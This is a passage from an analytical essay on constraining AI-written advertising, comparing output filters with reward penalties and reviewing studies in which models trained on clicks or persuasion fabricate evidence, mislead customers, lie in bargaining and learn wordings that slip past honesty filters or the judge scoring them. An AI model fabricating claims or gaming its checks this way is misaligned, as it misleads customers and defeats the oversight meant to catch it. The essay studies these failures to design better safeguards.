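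A limit can also change, for example when the shop rewrites its brand guide. *Structure-Dependent Regret and Constraint Violation Bounds for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) shows that a multiplier can follow a slowly changing limit without large swings, but faster change adds violations. A new brand guide or fact sheet usually changes the limits all at once.

Suppose the manufacturer switches to a thicker fabric, and the jacket no longer fits in a pocket. A and E are now false, although their wording hasn't changed. The log still lists a reward of 3.4 for A, and if the shop trains on that log, it will teach the policy to make a false claim. The clicks were recorded correctly, but the reward is wrong because it combines them with a verdict on honesty that no longer holds.

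The shop should therefore store the text, the clicks, the list of claims and the version of the fact sheet separately, not just the final reward. It can then check the old texts against a new fact sheet and recalculate the rewards. It can also rescore the whole archive when the voice rules change, without showing anyone a new advertisement. For example, if a new brand guide raises the minimum voice score from 0.7 to 0.9, A fails with its 0.85. A classifier trained on the old editors' decisions would need new labels first.

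Correcting the log does not change the model, which has already learned to write "pocket". The shop has to block the phrase some other way until it retrains the model. A product change can also make a false claim true. If the new fabric is waterproof, B should no longer score zero, but the shop has no recent clicks for B because it has been blocking B.

Return data also needs a fresh start, since a low return rate for the old jacket is weak evidence about the new one. A pessimistic bandit that keeps the old data will greatly underestimate its uncertainty, and it should go back to small shares. The most urgent problem is that conservative and pessimistic bandits both fall back on a trusted text when uncertainty is high, and here that text is A, which makes a false claim about the new jacket. Without a new check, they would send that claim to almost everyone.

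## Filtering finished text: strengths and leaks

When the jacket no longer fits in a pocket, the shop can add a rule to its filter and block every text that contains the word "pocket" within the hour. The rule applies to the policy's later texts, the trusted text A and anything an employee types by hand. Retraining takes longer, and under a KL penalty it makes the word rarer without eliminating it. Google's advertising tools offer a similarly quick change. According to Google's *Use text guidelines with Performance Max and Search campaigns (beta)*, an advertiser's new rule also applies to texts the system has already generated, and those that break it stop running.

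A filter can also log its verdict on each text, the rule behind that verdict and the version of the fact sheet it used, which helps when a customer complains about a particular advertisement. A penalty in the objective leaves no comparable record of why the policy avoided a claim.

The shop can also test the filter separately by rerunning it on its 200 labelled advertisements after every change, whichever model writes the texts. If the shop rents a model from another company, it may have no access to the objective and can then use only a filter and instructions.

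### When a filter costs nothing

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that under ideal conditions a filter does not reduce a system's performance in the long run. This addresses the worry that filters get in the way of learning because the system keeps proposing things it isn't allowed to do. The intended applications are robots and vehicles, but the theorem covers any learner that chooses actions for reward.

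They treat a filter as a function that takes the situation and a proposed action, and returns the action that the system carries out. A filter is *perfect* if everything it returns is safe and it returns every safe proposal unchanged. With such a filter in place:

1. Nothing unsafe happens during training, however bad the proposals are.
2. A learning method that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges behind the filter.
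3. The best policy learned behind the filter, when run through the same filter, earns as much in the long run as the best policy that is always safe.

The original jacket example shows why the third part is true. Suppose the filter replaces B with A. Proposing either A or B then earns 3.4, because readers see A in both cases. Proposing D ("Keeps off a shower, fits in a pocket") earns 3.6. The filter turns every proposal into an honest text and leaves honest texts unchanged, so the highest reward for any proposal is the highest reward for any honest text. A learner that maximises reward after filtering therefore solves the same problem as one that can only choose honest texts.

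The guarantee covers the policy and the filter together. If the filter replaced B with D, proposing B would earn 3.6, and a policy that always wrote B would count as optimal. Readers would see only D while the filter was in place, but they would see B if someone removed it.

An honesty judge meets some of the theorem's conditions but not the most important ones:

| Condition | Does the shop's judge meet it? |
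|---|---|
| The filter stops every unsafe action | No. It missed 10% of dishonest texts in the audit, and 27% of omissions and paltering |
| The filter stops nothing else | No. It flagged 4% of honest texts. If it always blocks D, the best honest text left is A, and the shop loses 0.2 points |
| The same filter runs in training and in use | It can, if the shop trains behind the filter it will use |
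| Rewards and the filter stay the same over time | Only for short periods, because click rates and the fact sheet change |
| The system starts from a safe position, with a safe action always available | Yes, because the shop can always show nothing |

The first failure matters most because the learner still learns to produce the most rewarding text that gets through the filter's gaps, and that text may be false.

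Oh and colleagues tested their theory on a simulated car in two driving tasks. One filter simulated what would happen after each proposed action and checked that the car could still reach a stop. It allowed no violations in five training runs on each task. The other filter, which relied on a neural network's estimate of whether the car was safe, allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred with two methods that trained without a filter. After training with either filter, the car performed at least as well as it did with those two methods.

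An honesty judge is more like the second filter, because the shop can't simulate what a reader will believe as reliably as software can simulate a car braking.

### What gets past a fallible filter

Suppose a filter catches 90% of false texts and wrongly blocks 2% of honest ones. If 20 of every 100 drafts are false, it passes 2 false texts and 78.4 honest ones, so 2.5% of the published texts are false. If 60 are false, it passes 6 false texts and 39.2 honest ones, and the false share rises to 13.3%.

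The filter is equally accurate in both cases. It always divides the ratio of false to honest texts by 9.8 (0.98 / 0.10), so training can cancel its effect by multiplying that ratio by 9.8. This raises the false share of drafts from 20% to 71%, and 20% of published texts are then false, the same share as before training with no filter. Under a KL penalty, B's lead of 0.8 points over A multiplies the ratio by e^(0.8/β), so training on clicks cancels the filter's effect when β is about 0.35.

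Selecting among drafts makes the leak worse. Many systems write several drafts, discard those that fail the filter and publish the remaining one with the highest predicted click rate. If false claims attract more clicks, any that the filter misses will tend to be chosen. If 20% of drafts are false and the filter misses 10% of those, each draft has a 2% chance of being false and passing. The chance that at least one of ten drafts does so is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%.

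| Drafts per advertisement | False share of published texts, 20% of drafts false | False share of published texts, 60% of drafts false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 13.3% |
| 10 | 18% | 46% |
| 50 | 64% | 95% |

These figures assume that the filter's misses are independent and that any false text it misses is predicted to get more clicks than the true ones, so real figures will often be lower.

The shop can limit the damage by first picking the draft with the highest predicted click rate, then running the filter on that draft alone and publishing a trusted text if the filter blocks it. With ten drafts and 20% of them false, the top draft is false 89% of the time and the filter misses a tenth of those, so 8.9% of published texts are false. More drafts can't push that share above 10%. But the shop would publish the trusted text about 80% of the time, which removes most of the benefit of generating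 new ones.

### Whether the generator learns from what passed

A model can learn which wordings get past a filter only if someone updates the model or its instructions based on the filter's results. Without such updates, it writes the same mix of drafts whether or not the filter blocks them. Weaver, presenting Alexander's case for building rules in, writes that adding filters after optimisation makes the AI "search for edge cases", but this can happen only when the model gets such updates.

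The picture changes when the generator learns from clicks. Let F be the text "Tested in heavy rain", and suppose it gets as many clicks as B. The starting model writes A 80% of the time, B 18% and F 2%. The filter always catches B and never catches F, so it catches 90% of false drafts, and it wrongly blocks nothing. With a KL penalty of β = 0.2, training leads to these results:

| What the generator learns from | A | B | F | Drafts blocked | False share of published texts |
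|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 18% | 2% | 18% | 2.4% |
| Predicted clicks on every draft, with no sight of the filter | 7% | 84% | 9% | 84% | 58% |
| Clicks on passed drafts, and zero for blocked ones | 42% | 0% | 58% | 0% | 58% |

A built-in gate with the same judge would produce exactly the last row, because it would also give B no reward and F its full reward.

The two trained generators publish the same share of false texts. In both cases the filter removes B, which leaves A and F, and F has the same lead in clicks. The generators differ in how many drafts the filter blocks. A shop that watched only the block rate would see it fall to zero in the last case and might conclude that the policy had become honest.

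So Alexander's claim depends on whether the generator learns from clicks. If it doesn't, the filter works about as well as its error rates suggest. If it does, building the rule into the objective avoids wasted drafts but still misses the same violations. This calculation leaves out a possible wider effect. A language model that gets no reward for storm claims may also become less likely to write F, or it may learn to reword the storm claims. Only experiments can show which effect is larger.

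Freezing the writing model doesn't help much if another part of the system learns. A contextual bandit that chooses among the texts that pass the filter will learn to show F. The same happens, more slowly, if employees paste the month's best advertisements into the model's instructions as examples.

### What to record when the filter blocks a draft

The shop also has to decide what feedback the learner gets when the filter blocks a draft. It can draw another draft without recording the block, record a penalty for the blocked draft, or show a substitute and record that as the action taken.

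This choice affects the probabilities in the log. A system can estimate how a new policy would have performed by reweighting old results. It multiplies each click by the new policy's probability of showing that text, divided by the old system's probability of showing it. If the logged probability is wrong, the estimate is wrong too.

Suppose the policy writes A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. The filter passes every draft of A, and each draft of B has a 10% chance of passing. There is no KL penalty.

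| When the filter blocks B | Actual chance that a reader sees A | Average reward the learner sees for B | False share of published texts after long training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redraw until a draft passes | 95.9% | 4.2 | 100% |
| Show nothing and record zero | 70% | 0.42 | Near 0% |
| Show A and give the draft the result | 97% | 3.48 | 10% |

Silent redrawing does the most harm. If the log keeps the policy's original 70% probability for A, the reweighted estimate of A's click rate is 0.959 × 3.4% / 0.7, or about 4.7%, which is higher than B's real rate. To correct this, the system must multiply each text's probability by its chance of passing and divide by the overall pass rate, here 73%. It can estimate the pass rate from the number of drafts it needed, if it logs them.

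Correct probabilities don't fix the learning, because the drafts blocked for being false are missing from the data. A learner that averages clicks over published texts leaves out the blocked copies of B. The copies that pass have a click rate of 4.2%, against 3.4% for A, so the learner writes more of B. Once it writes only B, the system redraws until a copy passes, and every published text is false. If the system stops after five drafts and shows A instead, 41% of published texts are still false.

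Recording zero for a blocked draft keeps B in the data. B's average reward then falls to a tenth of 4.2, far below A's, so the policy stops writing it. The log also correctly records that the policy drafted A 70% of the time and B 30%.

The score for a blocked draft has to be lower than any reward an honest text can earn, and zero isn't always low enough. If the reward for e-mails subtracts unsubscribes, every honest e-mail to some readers may earn a negative reward. If blocked drafts score zero, the policy's best option for those readers would be to write dishonest drafts, and one in ten of those would get past the filter.

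When the filter substitutes A for blocked text, the correct probability for A is 97%, because the policy writes A 70% of the time and the filter changes another 27% to A. Oh and colleagues define the policy that the system carries out in the same way, giving each final action the combined probability of all the proposals that lead to it. In their proof, the learner credits the result to its original proposal. B then gets A's clicks nine times in ten and its own the rest of the time, for an average click rate of 3.48%, so training slightly favors B over A. If the log credits A's clicks to A instead, the blocked drafts again disappear from the data and B appears to have a click rate of 4.2%. In both cases, the policy drifts towards B, although readers see B no more than 10% of the time.

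The shop can show A to the reader and still record zero for the draft. It then has to log the draft, its probability, the verdict, the text the reader saw and the result. This protects against random misses, but not against F, which the filter never catches and which keeps its full reward under all of these methods. Once the filter's verdicts feed into training, the shop also needs another check that stays independent of training.

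### Steering a frozen model as it writes

A middle option leaves the model unchanged and uses a combined score to steer what it writes. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* calls its version LARA. As in Safe RLHF, separate models score reward and cost, and the system favours texts with a high value of

reward − λ × cost

The developer sets the multiplier λ once, using sample drafts from the frozen model on a small set of prompts. For any λ, software can reweight those drafts by the score and calculate their average cost. A higher λ never raises that average, so the software can find the right λ by repeatedly halving the search range.

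Suppose the frozen jacket model writes A 70% of the time and B 30%, β is 0.5, and the shop wants B at no more than 1%. A λ of 2 leaves B at 3.7%, and a λ of 3 lowers it to 0.5%. The midpoint, 2.5, gives 1.4%, and a few more steps narrow λ to about 2.67. If the shop changes its limit, it can repeat the search without retraining the model.

The simplest way to apply the score is *best-of-N*, in which the model writes N complete texts and the system publishes the highest-scoring one. The limit then applies only to the average cost.

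LARA can also steer the model word by word, but the system then has to score unfinished text, so λ is only a rule of thumb. "Tested in heavy rain" is misleading as a complete advertisement, but honest if the next words are "and it leaked". An exact calculation would have to account for every possible continuation. In LARA's tests, the best word-by-word method worked by predicting the score of the finished text, while a method that scored fragments with a model trained on whole answers did poorly.

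The tests used two models of about 3 billion parameters each. On one of them, a Llama model, the search gave a λ of 0.6. With best-of-N, smaller values violated the limit and larger ones made answers less helpful than they needed to be. At 0.6, best-of-N had the best balance of helpfulness and safety among the methods that leave the model unchanged, but Safe RLHF, which retrains the model, did better.

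The benefit of adjusting λ also depended on the judge. GPT-4o-mini's scores for the best-of-N answers differed little between λ values of 0, 0.6 and 2. The developers point out that its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialised scoring models. Such closely linked ratings would make a trade-off between the two qualities hard to detect. That explanation is plausible, but the result would look the same if part of the improvement were an artefact of the specialised models' scoring.

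In the jacket example, LARA has the same weakness as filtering and then selecting, because each extra draft is another chance to produce a false text that the cost model misses. Like other limits on averages, it suits brand voice better than honesty.

### How Google and Meta apply advertisers' rules

Google's *About text customization in Search campaigns* describes a system that generates headlines and descriptions from the advertiser's landing page, existing advertisements and keywords. Google's models check these lines for accuracy against the landing page. The system then shows the combination of lines that it predicts will perform best, and a generated line runs only if Google predicts that it will beat the advertiser's own. Because selection follows the check, a false line that the check misses has an advantage, but how often this happens depends on the check's miss rate, which Google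 does not give.

The check also depends on the landing page being accurate. If the page wrongly calls the jacket waterproof, a generated headline can repeat the claim and still pass. Google tells advertisers to keep their sites accurate and to monitor the generated text. It reviews generated lines at least every 48 hours, so after the change of fabric, "fits in a pocket" could run for up to two days even if the shop corrected its page at once. Generated text is on by default in Performance Max, a type of campaign that runs across Google's advertising services, according to Google's *About text customization in Performance Max campaigns*.

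Advertisers add their own rules through a feature called text guidelines. *We're expanding beta access to text guidelines for all advertisers globally* (Grover, 2026) announced its worldwide beta release in February. Each campaign can have up to 25 banned terms and 40 plain-language restrictions.

Text can easily express a banned idea without using the banned term. Google warns that a ban on "Cheap" does not stop the Japanese equivalent, and that a ban on "$" does not stop prices. A ban on "waterproof" would not block "Stays dry in any storm". The shop would do better with a restriction such as "Don't imply that the jacket is waterproof, e.g. 'Stays dry in any storm'". Google recommends including an example in restrictions of this kind, which also apply across languages.

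The restrictions can describe a tone of voice, but they have to be firm and specific. Google lists "My ads should bring joy" as too vague, and says the model can't follow requests that begin "If possible". It also warns that badly chosen rules can remove many good texts and hurt a campaign's results. This is the false-alarm problem again, but here the advertiser's own rules cause it.

Google is moving these rules into a tool called AI Brief, which shows sample texts and lets the advertiser give feedback before committing. Google's announcement, *AI Max Turns 1 with new ways to steer performance*, also promises disclaimers that always appear in the advertisement. The shop could use one for "plus €9 delivery", which would be more reliable than expecting the model to include it. In October, Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Ads Text Customization Asset Previews* that advertisers could also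 preview the generated texts in their Search campaigns.

Meta leaves more of the checking to the advertiser. *Get Started with the Generative AI Features on Marketing API*, a guide for developers, makes advertisers responsible for previewing generated texts and offers no warranty of accuracy. When software creates an advertisement and turns on text generation in the same request, the advertisement stays paused until the advertiser activates it. If any suggestion is unacceptable, the guide's remedy is to recreate the advertisement without text generation.

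The guide's example shows why someone should read the suggestions. The advertiser's text is "Buy some cool LED TV at cheap price". One generated version adds a claim of an "unbeatable price", and another adds that the televisions are "high-quality". The first might count as puffery, but a shop that checks claims against a fact sheet would want evidence for the second.

MediaPost's *Meta To Advertisers* reports that Meta also lets advertisers set the tone of generated text and list words to keep out of it. Jon Loomer's *Branding in Ads Manager* compares the branding settings to a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before it writes. So Meta's controls combine an instruction about voice, a simple word filter and a human check.

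Human reviewers can't catch a problem in output they don't know exists. PPC Land (2026) reports that Meta automatically enrolled the outdoor retailer REI in a tool that alters images. A distorted picture of a bicycle then ran on Instagram for about a week without REI's knowledge. Meta has since begun testing an approval process that lets a team review changes inside its advertising software.

When Meta's tools base new advertisements on ones that performed well, they create a learning loop even if nobody retrains the model. If "Tested in heavy rain" passes the checks and gets many clicks, the tools can use it as a pattern for the next set of advertisements.

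## What tests of built-in rules have found

The jacket calculations depend on three assumptions: false claims attract clicks, the system learns to make those claims during training, and a penalty then removes them. Researchers have tested all three, mostly with small models and simulated audiences.

### Training on sales alone

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) asked whether models that learn only from success become less honest when writing sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. In the sales task, two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, wrote one-paragraph pitches for electronics listed on Amazon. Their instructions were to encourage purchases while "staying true to the provided description". Each model wrote two pitches per product, and 20 simulated shoppers with different personalities chose between them.

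El and Zou trained the model in two ways. The first fine-tuned it on the pitches that most shoppers preferred. The second, which they call text feedback, also taught it to predict the shoppers' comments on both pitches. Neither method rewarded honesty. GPT-4o then checked pitches for 1,024 new products for anything likely to count as an unfair or deceptive practice.

| Model and training | Win rate against the untrained model | Misleading pitches before | Misleading pitches after |
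|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, preferred pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, preferred pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

One product was a protective case for a sports watch. The untrained model's pitch didn't mention the material. After training on preferred pitches, the model's pitch included "high-quality materials", and after text feedback it described the case as soft, flexible silicone. The product description doesn't mention silicone, so the jacket shop's checker would label that claim unsupported.

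Misleading pitches became slightly more common in all four rows. Llama's rise from 2.28% to 2.60% is about three more pitches in 1,024, and the judge's inconsistency could explain it. El and Zou ran the judge three times on each set of pitches, and it flagged 18, 26 and 26 before training and 28, 26 and 26 after.

A repeat of the experiment, which described the simulated shoppers only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in an urban or rural area, gives better evidence. After Llama was trained with text feedback, the share of its pitches that were misleading rose from 2.44% to 3.58%, and every run of the judge after training flagged more pitches than any run before training. Misrepresentation rose in all eight combinations of the two models, two training methods and two audiences. The evidence that training increases misrepresentation in sales is therefore fairly convincing,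 but the size of the increase is very uncertain.

The figures in the abstract are harder to interpret because some of them combine results from different experiments. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The sales figure comes from Llama trained on preferred pitches, for which misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%. The deception figure comes from Llama trained with text feedback. The "increase in sales" is the number of percentage points by which the trained model's win rate exceeded 50%. For elections, the 4.9% gain in votes comes from Llama, while the increases of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populism come from Qwen, which gained 2.4 points in votes in that run. The social media figures all come from one model and method. The abstract had the same pairings when El and Zou presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICML in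 2026.

The misrepresentation that the judge flagged can't account for most of the extra sales either. The judge flagged 2.6% of the pitches from Llama with text feedback. If all of those pitches had won their comparisons instead of half, the overall win rate would have risen by 1.3 points, but the actual gain was 5.9. The rest must have come from honest improvements or from exaggeration that the judge didn't flag.

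The simulated gains carried over to people. El and Zou showed 38 participants pairs of pitches for 49 products and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the pitch from the trained Llama model in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. The reported significance test treats these choices as independent, but 19 people judged each pair, so the result is less certain than reported. El and Zou also measured only how persuasive the pitches were, not whether participants noticed or minded false claims.

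El and Zou measured five kinds of harm in two models and found that harm increased in nine of the ten cases. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts. The judge measured this by looking for numbers that weren't in the source article. The share of posts with such numbers fell from 7.78% to 6.64% with one training method and to 5.53% with the other, even though the simulated users liked the trained model's posts more. With the second audience, disinformation in election statements did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Training for approval seems to reduce honesty in some tasks and not in others, so a company needs to measure the effect on its own texts and customers.

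### Bargaining and customer service

Honesty fell more clearly in a study of bargaining. In *Used Car Salesbots* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), language models haggled over groceries. Each side had a private limit, and the reward was the trained side's share of the gap between the two limits. If a seller would accept $1 for a bag of rice and a buyer would pay up to $2, the gap is $1. With a $1 gap, training the buyer when only the buyer knew both limits lowered the price by about 45 cents. Training the seller when only the seller knew both raised it by 35 or 47 cents, depending on the training method. In the second case, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so buyers lost money on average.

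A judge rated honesty from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full openness. Training lowered the buyer's score by 0.35 and the seller's by up to 0.72. A KL penalty in the objective didn't prevent the decline. The training experiments used only one model, Qwen3-8B. The absolute scores depended on the judge, but the scores from a second judge also fell.

Pressure to sell can have a similar effect without training. In a replay of commercial conversations, *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) found that telling a model to sell made it offer customers a next step more often, but also made it commit to things that its information did not support.

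Models respond very differently to such pressure. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) put 18 models in the role of a customer-service agent. In a typical case, the company owed the customer a refund. The experimenters first checked that the model knew what the customer was owed, then gave it a business incentive to deny the claim, without telling it to lie. GPT-5.5 never lied in these cases and Claude Opus 4.8 almost never did, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half of them.

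The same study trained a few open models further. Rewarding honesty reduced lying, but rewarding outcomes that favoured the company did not significantly increase it. This is some evidence against a general rule that commercial rewards produce lies, although the training was fairly small-scale. One kind of training did not change how often the models lied under the incentive but made their lies in ordinary conversations more successful, which an audit that only counted lies would have missed.

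### A courtroom with a fixed list of evidence

Open-ended sales pitches make it hard to tell a fact the model invented from one it knows. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using 1,221 criminal cases heard at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. (The team is from Microsoft Research and Princeton, and is not the Baidu team behind Interactor.) Each case has a fixed list of evidence, so any new witness, object or document the model mentions is a fabrication.

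The model plays the prosecutor and has three turns to persuade a juror, played by a larger model, Qwen3.5-35B. After each turn the juror states a probability that the defendant is guilty. The reward is

final probability − starting probability

plus a small bonus for using the right format. A prosecutor who moves the juror from 0.1 to 0.7 earns 0.6, whatever the method. The standard prompt tells the prosecutor to be honest about the evidence, but the reward does not depend on it.

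Wei and colleagues trained Qwen models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters for 100 steps of GRPO, which scores each text against others written for the same prompt. They then tested the models on 100 new cases with a stubborn juror, whose belief starts at 0.1 and who asks for overwhelming proof. After training, the smaller model shifted the juror's belief by an average of 0.86, up from 0.49, and the larger model also by 0.86, up from 0.37. Fabrications rose from about one per game to more than six. In one theft case, the trained model cited a handwritten note and "a public-house surveillance video". Neither was in the evidence, and the trials in the collection end in 1913, before surveillance video existed.

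After training, the smaller model used false information in nearly every game against the stubborn juror, compared with 73% of games against a neutral one. An audience that is hard to persuade can increase the reward for lying if it can't check what it hears. The setup may explain part of this result, because the juror was told in its prompt that "the evidence they do reveal is always true". A more suspicious juror might have reduced the reward for fabrication. Most shoppers are in a similar position to the juror, though, because they can't test a jacket before they order it.

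The habit also spread to tasks the models weren't trained on. When they played a seller showing a house or a nutritionist giving advice, they invented substantially more facts than before, and the larger model invented more than twice as many.

Wei and colleagues labelled 8,800 games for the use of 42 persuasion strategies, 11 of which they class as misaligned, to see which tactics moved the juror. They first removed the average effect of each case and prompt, because some cases are easier to win and some prompts produce better arguments. False information, distortion of real evidence, and telling the juror what to believe were among the tactics most strongly linked to a larger shift. Logical argument was also linked to a larger shift, so honest persuasion worked too, but the reward did not distinguish it from the misaligned tactics.

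To test whether the models could still recognise their fabrications as false, Wei and colleagues collected fabricated claims from three stages of training and asked the model at each stage whether those claims were true. Later fabrications were more blatant, and a given model recognised them more easily. But as training went on, the models became worse at recognising any given set of fabrications, and they did worse still when questioned in the middle of the prosecutor's role. Training had apparently damaged their ability to judge the evidence as well as their tendency to report it faithfully. For the shop, a policy trained on clicks may therefore stop being a reliable source on what the fact sheet says.

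### Four attempts to stop the fabrication

Wei and colleagues tested four remedies on this game.

Before training, adding a list of all 42 strategies to the prompt and forbidding the 11 misaligned ones reduced the number of misaligned strategies per game by 6.2% for the smaller model and 13.8% for the larger. Training on persuasion then eroded this improvement. In some games, the model's written reasoning identified which strategies were forbidden, but its argument used them anyway.

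Before the reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the models on 614 games that contained no misaligned strategy. Examples from GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model, reduced misaligned strategies by 45.1% for the smaller model and 16.4% for the larger. This effect also faded during training, but those models still ended up somewhat better than models without the examples.

**A penalty.** The third remedy is a built-in rule like the jacket's fixed penalty:

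reward = change in belief − 0.3 × number of misaligned strategies used

After 200 steps, the smaller model used 56.7% fewer misaligned strategies and the larger one 55.3% fewer. The belief shift rose by 27.3% for the smaller model and 26.0% for the larger one. Training on persuasion alone had raised it by about 76% and 132%, respectively, though with a different prompt and half as many steps.

The penalty mostly reduced coercive tactics, such as telling the juror what to conclude, and had less effect on distortive tactics, which include false information and misrepresentation. The overall reduction therefore overstates the benefit for advertising, where distortion is the main problem.

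One possible reason fabrication persisted is that the formula penalizes each strategy only once per game, so six invented facts lower the score by the same 0.3 as one. If honest argument moves the juror by 0.3 and argument with invented evidence moves the juror by 0.8, fabrication still scores 0.5 after the penalty, more than honest argument. A penalty for each false claim, a gate, or a higher weight would have removed more of the incentive. Wei and colleagues tested only the weight of 0.3, so the result shows the limits of a moderate penalty, not of built-in rules in general.

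**Training in detection.** Wei and colleagues tested whether teaching models to tell true evidence from false would reduce fabrication. They added a second training goal, which was to label claims as true or fabricated. The examples included real evidence, paraphrases of it, and versions with one detail changed, so that the model could not rely on length or style. The model became nearly perfect at spotting fabrications, but the number of misaligned strategies barely changed. Conversely, models trained with the penalty fabricated less without becoming much better at spotting fabrications. A shop therefore can't expect a model to write honestly just because it is a good judge of honesty.

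Combining the list of strategies, GPT-5.4-mini's examples and the penalty gave the best overall result. Misaligned strategies fell by 72.1% for the smaller model and 60.5% for the larger, while the belief shift rose by 31.0% and 48.5%, respectively. Results were similar for a 14-billion-parameter model and in games with a different model as the juror.

One weakness is that the same model, Qwen3.5-35B, played the juror, set the penalties and audited the results. A policy could have learned to avoid the wording that this model flags, and the audit would have counted that as better behaviour. Wei and colleagues had people review the model's verdicts on 30 games, including some from models trained with the penalty. The reviewers agreed with 95% of the verdicts (kappa 0.81). This is reassuring, but they saw the model's verdicts first, which may have raised agreement. The sample also included no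 games from the end of the 200-step training.

A penalty can also change behaviour without retraining, if the model sees its effects. Yu (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, simulated an online marketplace in which language models acted as merchants. The merchants fabricated freely when it had no consequences for them, and much less once a reputation penalty reduced their sales. Yu also ran a placebo with the same timing, to check that the merchants weren't simply responding to an extra chance to reflect.

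### Baidu's rules inside the reward

The evidence from real customers comes mainly from RELATE, Baidu's search advertising system. Wang and colleagues turn its minimum levels of quality and diversity into soft terms in a single reward, so a high enough predicted conversion rate can make up for poor quality, as with any fixed penalty.

The reward has three parts:

- **Conversion:** a separate model predicts how likely a showing is to lead to a click and then a conversion.
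- **Quality:** this covers length, format, relevance, factual correctness and risk, where risk includes exaggerated or misleading claims.
- **Diversity:** the policy loses reward for phrases that appear too often across its advertisements. Without this, it tends to repeat a few successful formulas until readers tire of them.

Most of these scores apply to a whole text, so all its words are rewarded or penalized together. For some violations caused by a single word, Wang and colleagues penalize only that word. If "waterproof" is on the blacklist and the policy writes "Light, waterproof and easy to pack", a penalty on the whole text would also make "light" and "easy to pack" less likely, while a penalty on the word affects only "waterproof". This works for banned words and overused phrases, but not for "Stays dry in any storm", where each word is harmless but the claim as a whole is false.

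The researchers trained five versions, adding one element at a time to see what each contributes. *Semantic quality* is the closest of their measures to honesty because it combines relevance, correctness and risk.

| Rewards in training | Predicted conversion rate | Diversity | Semantic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and format only | 0.128% | 0.478 | 0.881 |
| Plus conversion | 0.450% | 0.211 | 0.658 |
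| Plus diversity | 0.320% | 0.894 | 0.621 |
| Plus semantic quality | 0.184% | 0.923 | 0.935 |
| The same, with penalties on single words | 0.203% | 0.965 | 0.939 |

Adding the conversion reward more than tripled the predicted conversion rate, but semantic quality fell from 0.881 to 0.658, as expected from the jacket example. The reward did not favour bad texts, but it did nothing to maintain relevance or correctness, so both declined when the policy began to optimise for conversions.

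With all the rules in place, semantic quality recovered to 0.935, but the predicted conversion rate fell from 0.450% to 0.184%. The diversity reward lowered the rate to 0.320%, and the quality reward caused the rest of the drop. Attaching penalties to single words then raised the conversion rate slightly. It also raised semantic quality by 0.004, which is too small a gain to mean much.

The table may overstate how much the extra rewards reduce conversions, for two reasons. Wang and colleagues took these measurements at step 150, and they describe the extra rewards as slowing the rise in conversions, so the gap might have narrowed with more training. The conversion rates are also predictions. The version that scored 0.450% had very low diversity, so it was repeating a few phrases that the prediction model rated highly, and real customers might have liked them less.

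In live use, the finished system did better on both conversions and compliance. Baidu compared three systems:

| System | Passed risk-control screening | Conversions compared with the oldest system |
|---|---|---|
| Older language model trained on high-click advertisements | 73.00% | – |
| Fine-tuned model with rules applied after writing | 82.70% | +5.25% |
| RELATE, with rules in the reward | 93.98% | +9.19% |

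If both percentages use the oldest system as their baseline, RELATE produced about 3.7% more conversions than the model with the clean-up step. Human raters compared 300 pairs of texts from the two systems. They preferred RELATE's text in 49% of pairs and the other model's in 9%, and saw no difference in 42%.

In one example, a baseline advertisement for a search on weight loss said that fat cells renew themselves every 90 days and promised a body that stays lean more easily. RELATE's version recommended losing 0.5 to 1 kilogram a week and gave a daily calorie range. This is one of a few cases that Wang and colleagues chose to present, so it does not show how common such changes are.

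The live results don't prove that rules work better in the objective than as a filter on the output, because the earlier model learned by imitation and RELATE by reinforcement. RELATE's reward also included predicted conversions and diversity, which could have raised conversions even if the rules had been applied as a filter instead.

The ablation came close to a fairer test. Its third version learned by reinforcement from conversion and diversity, without the reward for semantic quality that the fourth version had. Wang and colleagues report no comparison between the fourth version and the third version followed by the old clean-up step. Both would have learned in the same way, so a difference in compliance would have been much better evidence of where the rules belong.

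The screening still rejected 6% of RELATE's texts, about a third of the earlier system's rate, so Baidu still needs the filter. Passing the screening doesn't prove that a text is honest. The screening checks for compliance with advertising rules and for known risks, and an advertisement that misleads with true statements may pass.

A rule can also cause damage that conversion figures don't show. *R^3* (2026) describes a system for rewriting advertisements that break a platform's rules. When its developers rewarded only compliance, the system produced compliant texts but changed far more than it needed to. Adding a reward for making few edits reduced the unnecessary changes, and a third reward, for coherence, preserved meaning and fluency. In a three-day live test, advertisers were 21% more likely to adopt the system's rewrites than those from a model trained only on examples. A brand that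 cares about its voice also has reason to keep corrections small.

### What the rules cost

Adding a rule can lower the click rate in two ways. Some of the lost clicks came from the violations themselves, and no honest system can keep them. Honest texts could have earned the rest if the policy had learned to write them. In the jacket example, B gets 4.2% and the best honest text, D, gets 3.6%, so requiring honesty lowers the click rate by at least 0.6 points. If training settles on A, which gets 3.4%, the shop loses another 0.2 points with no benefit to anyone.

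The courtroom results suggest that the second kind of loss can be large. Under the same penalty, the 8-billion-parameter model's gain in persuasiveness was almost twice as large when it was first given GPT-5.4-mini's clean examples. So without the examples, the model probably failed to find honest arguments that would have worked.

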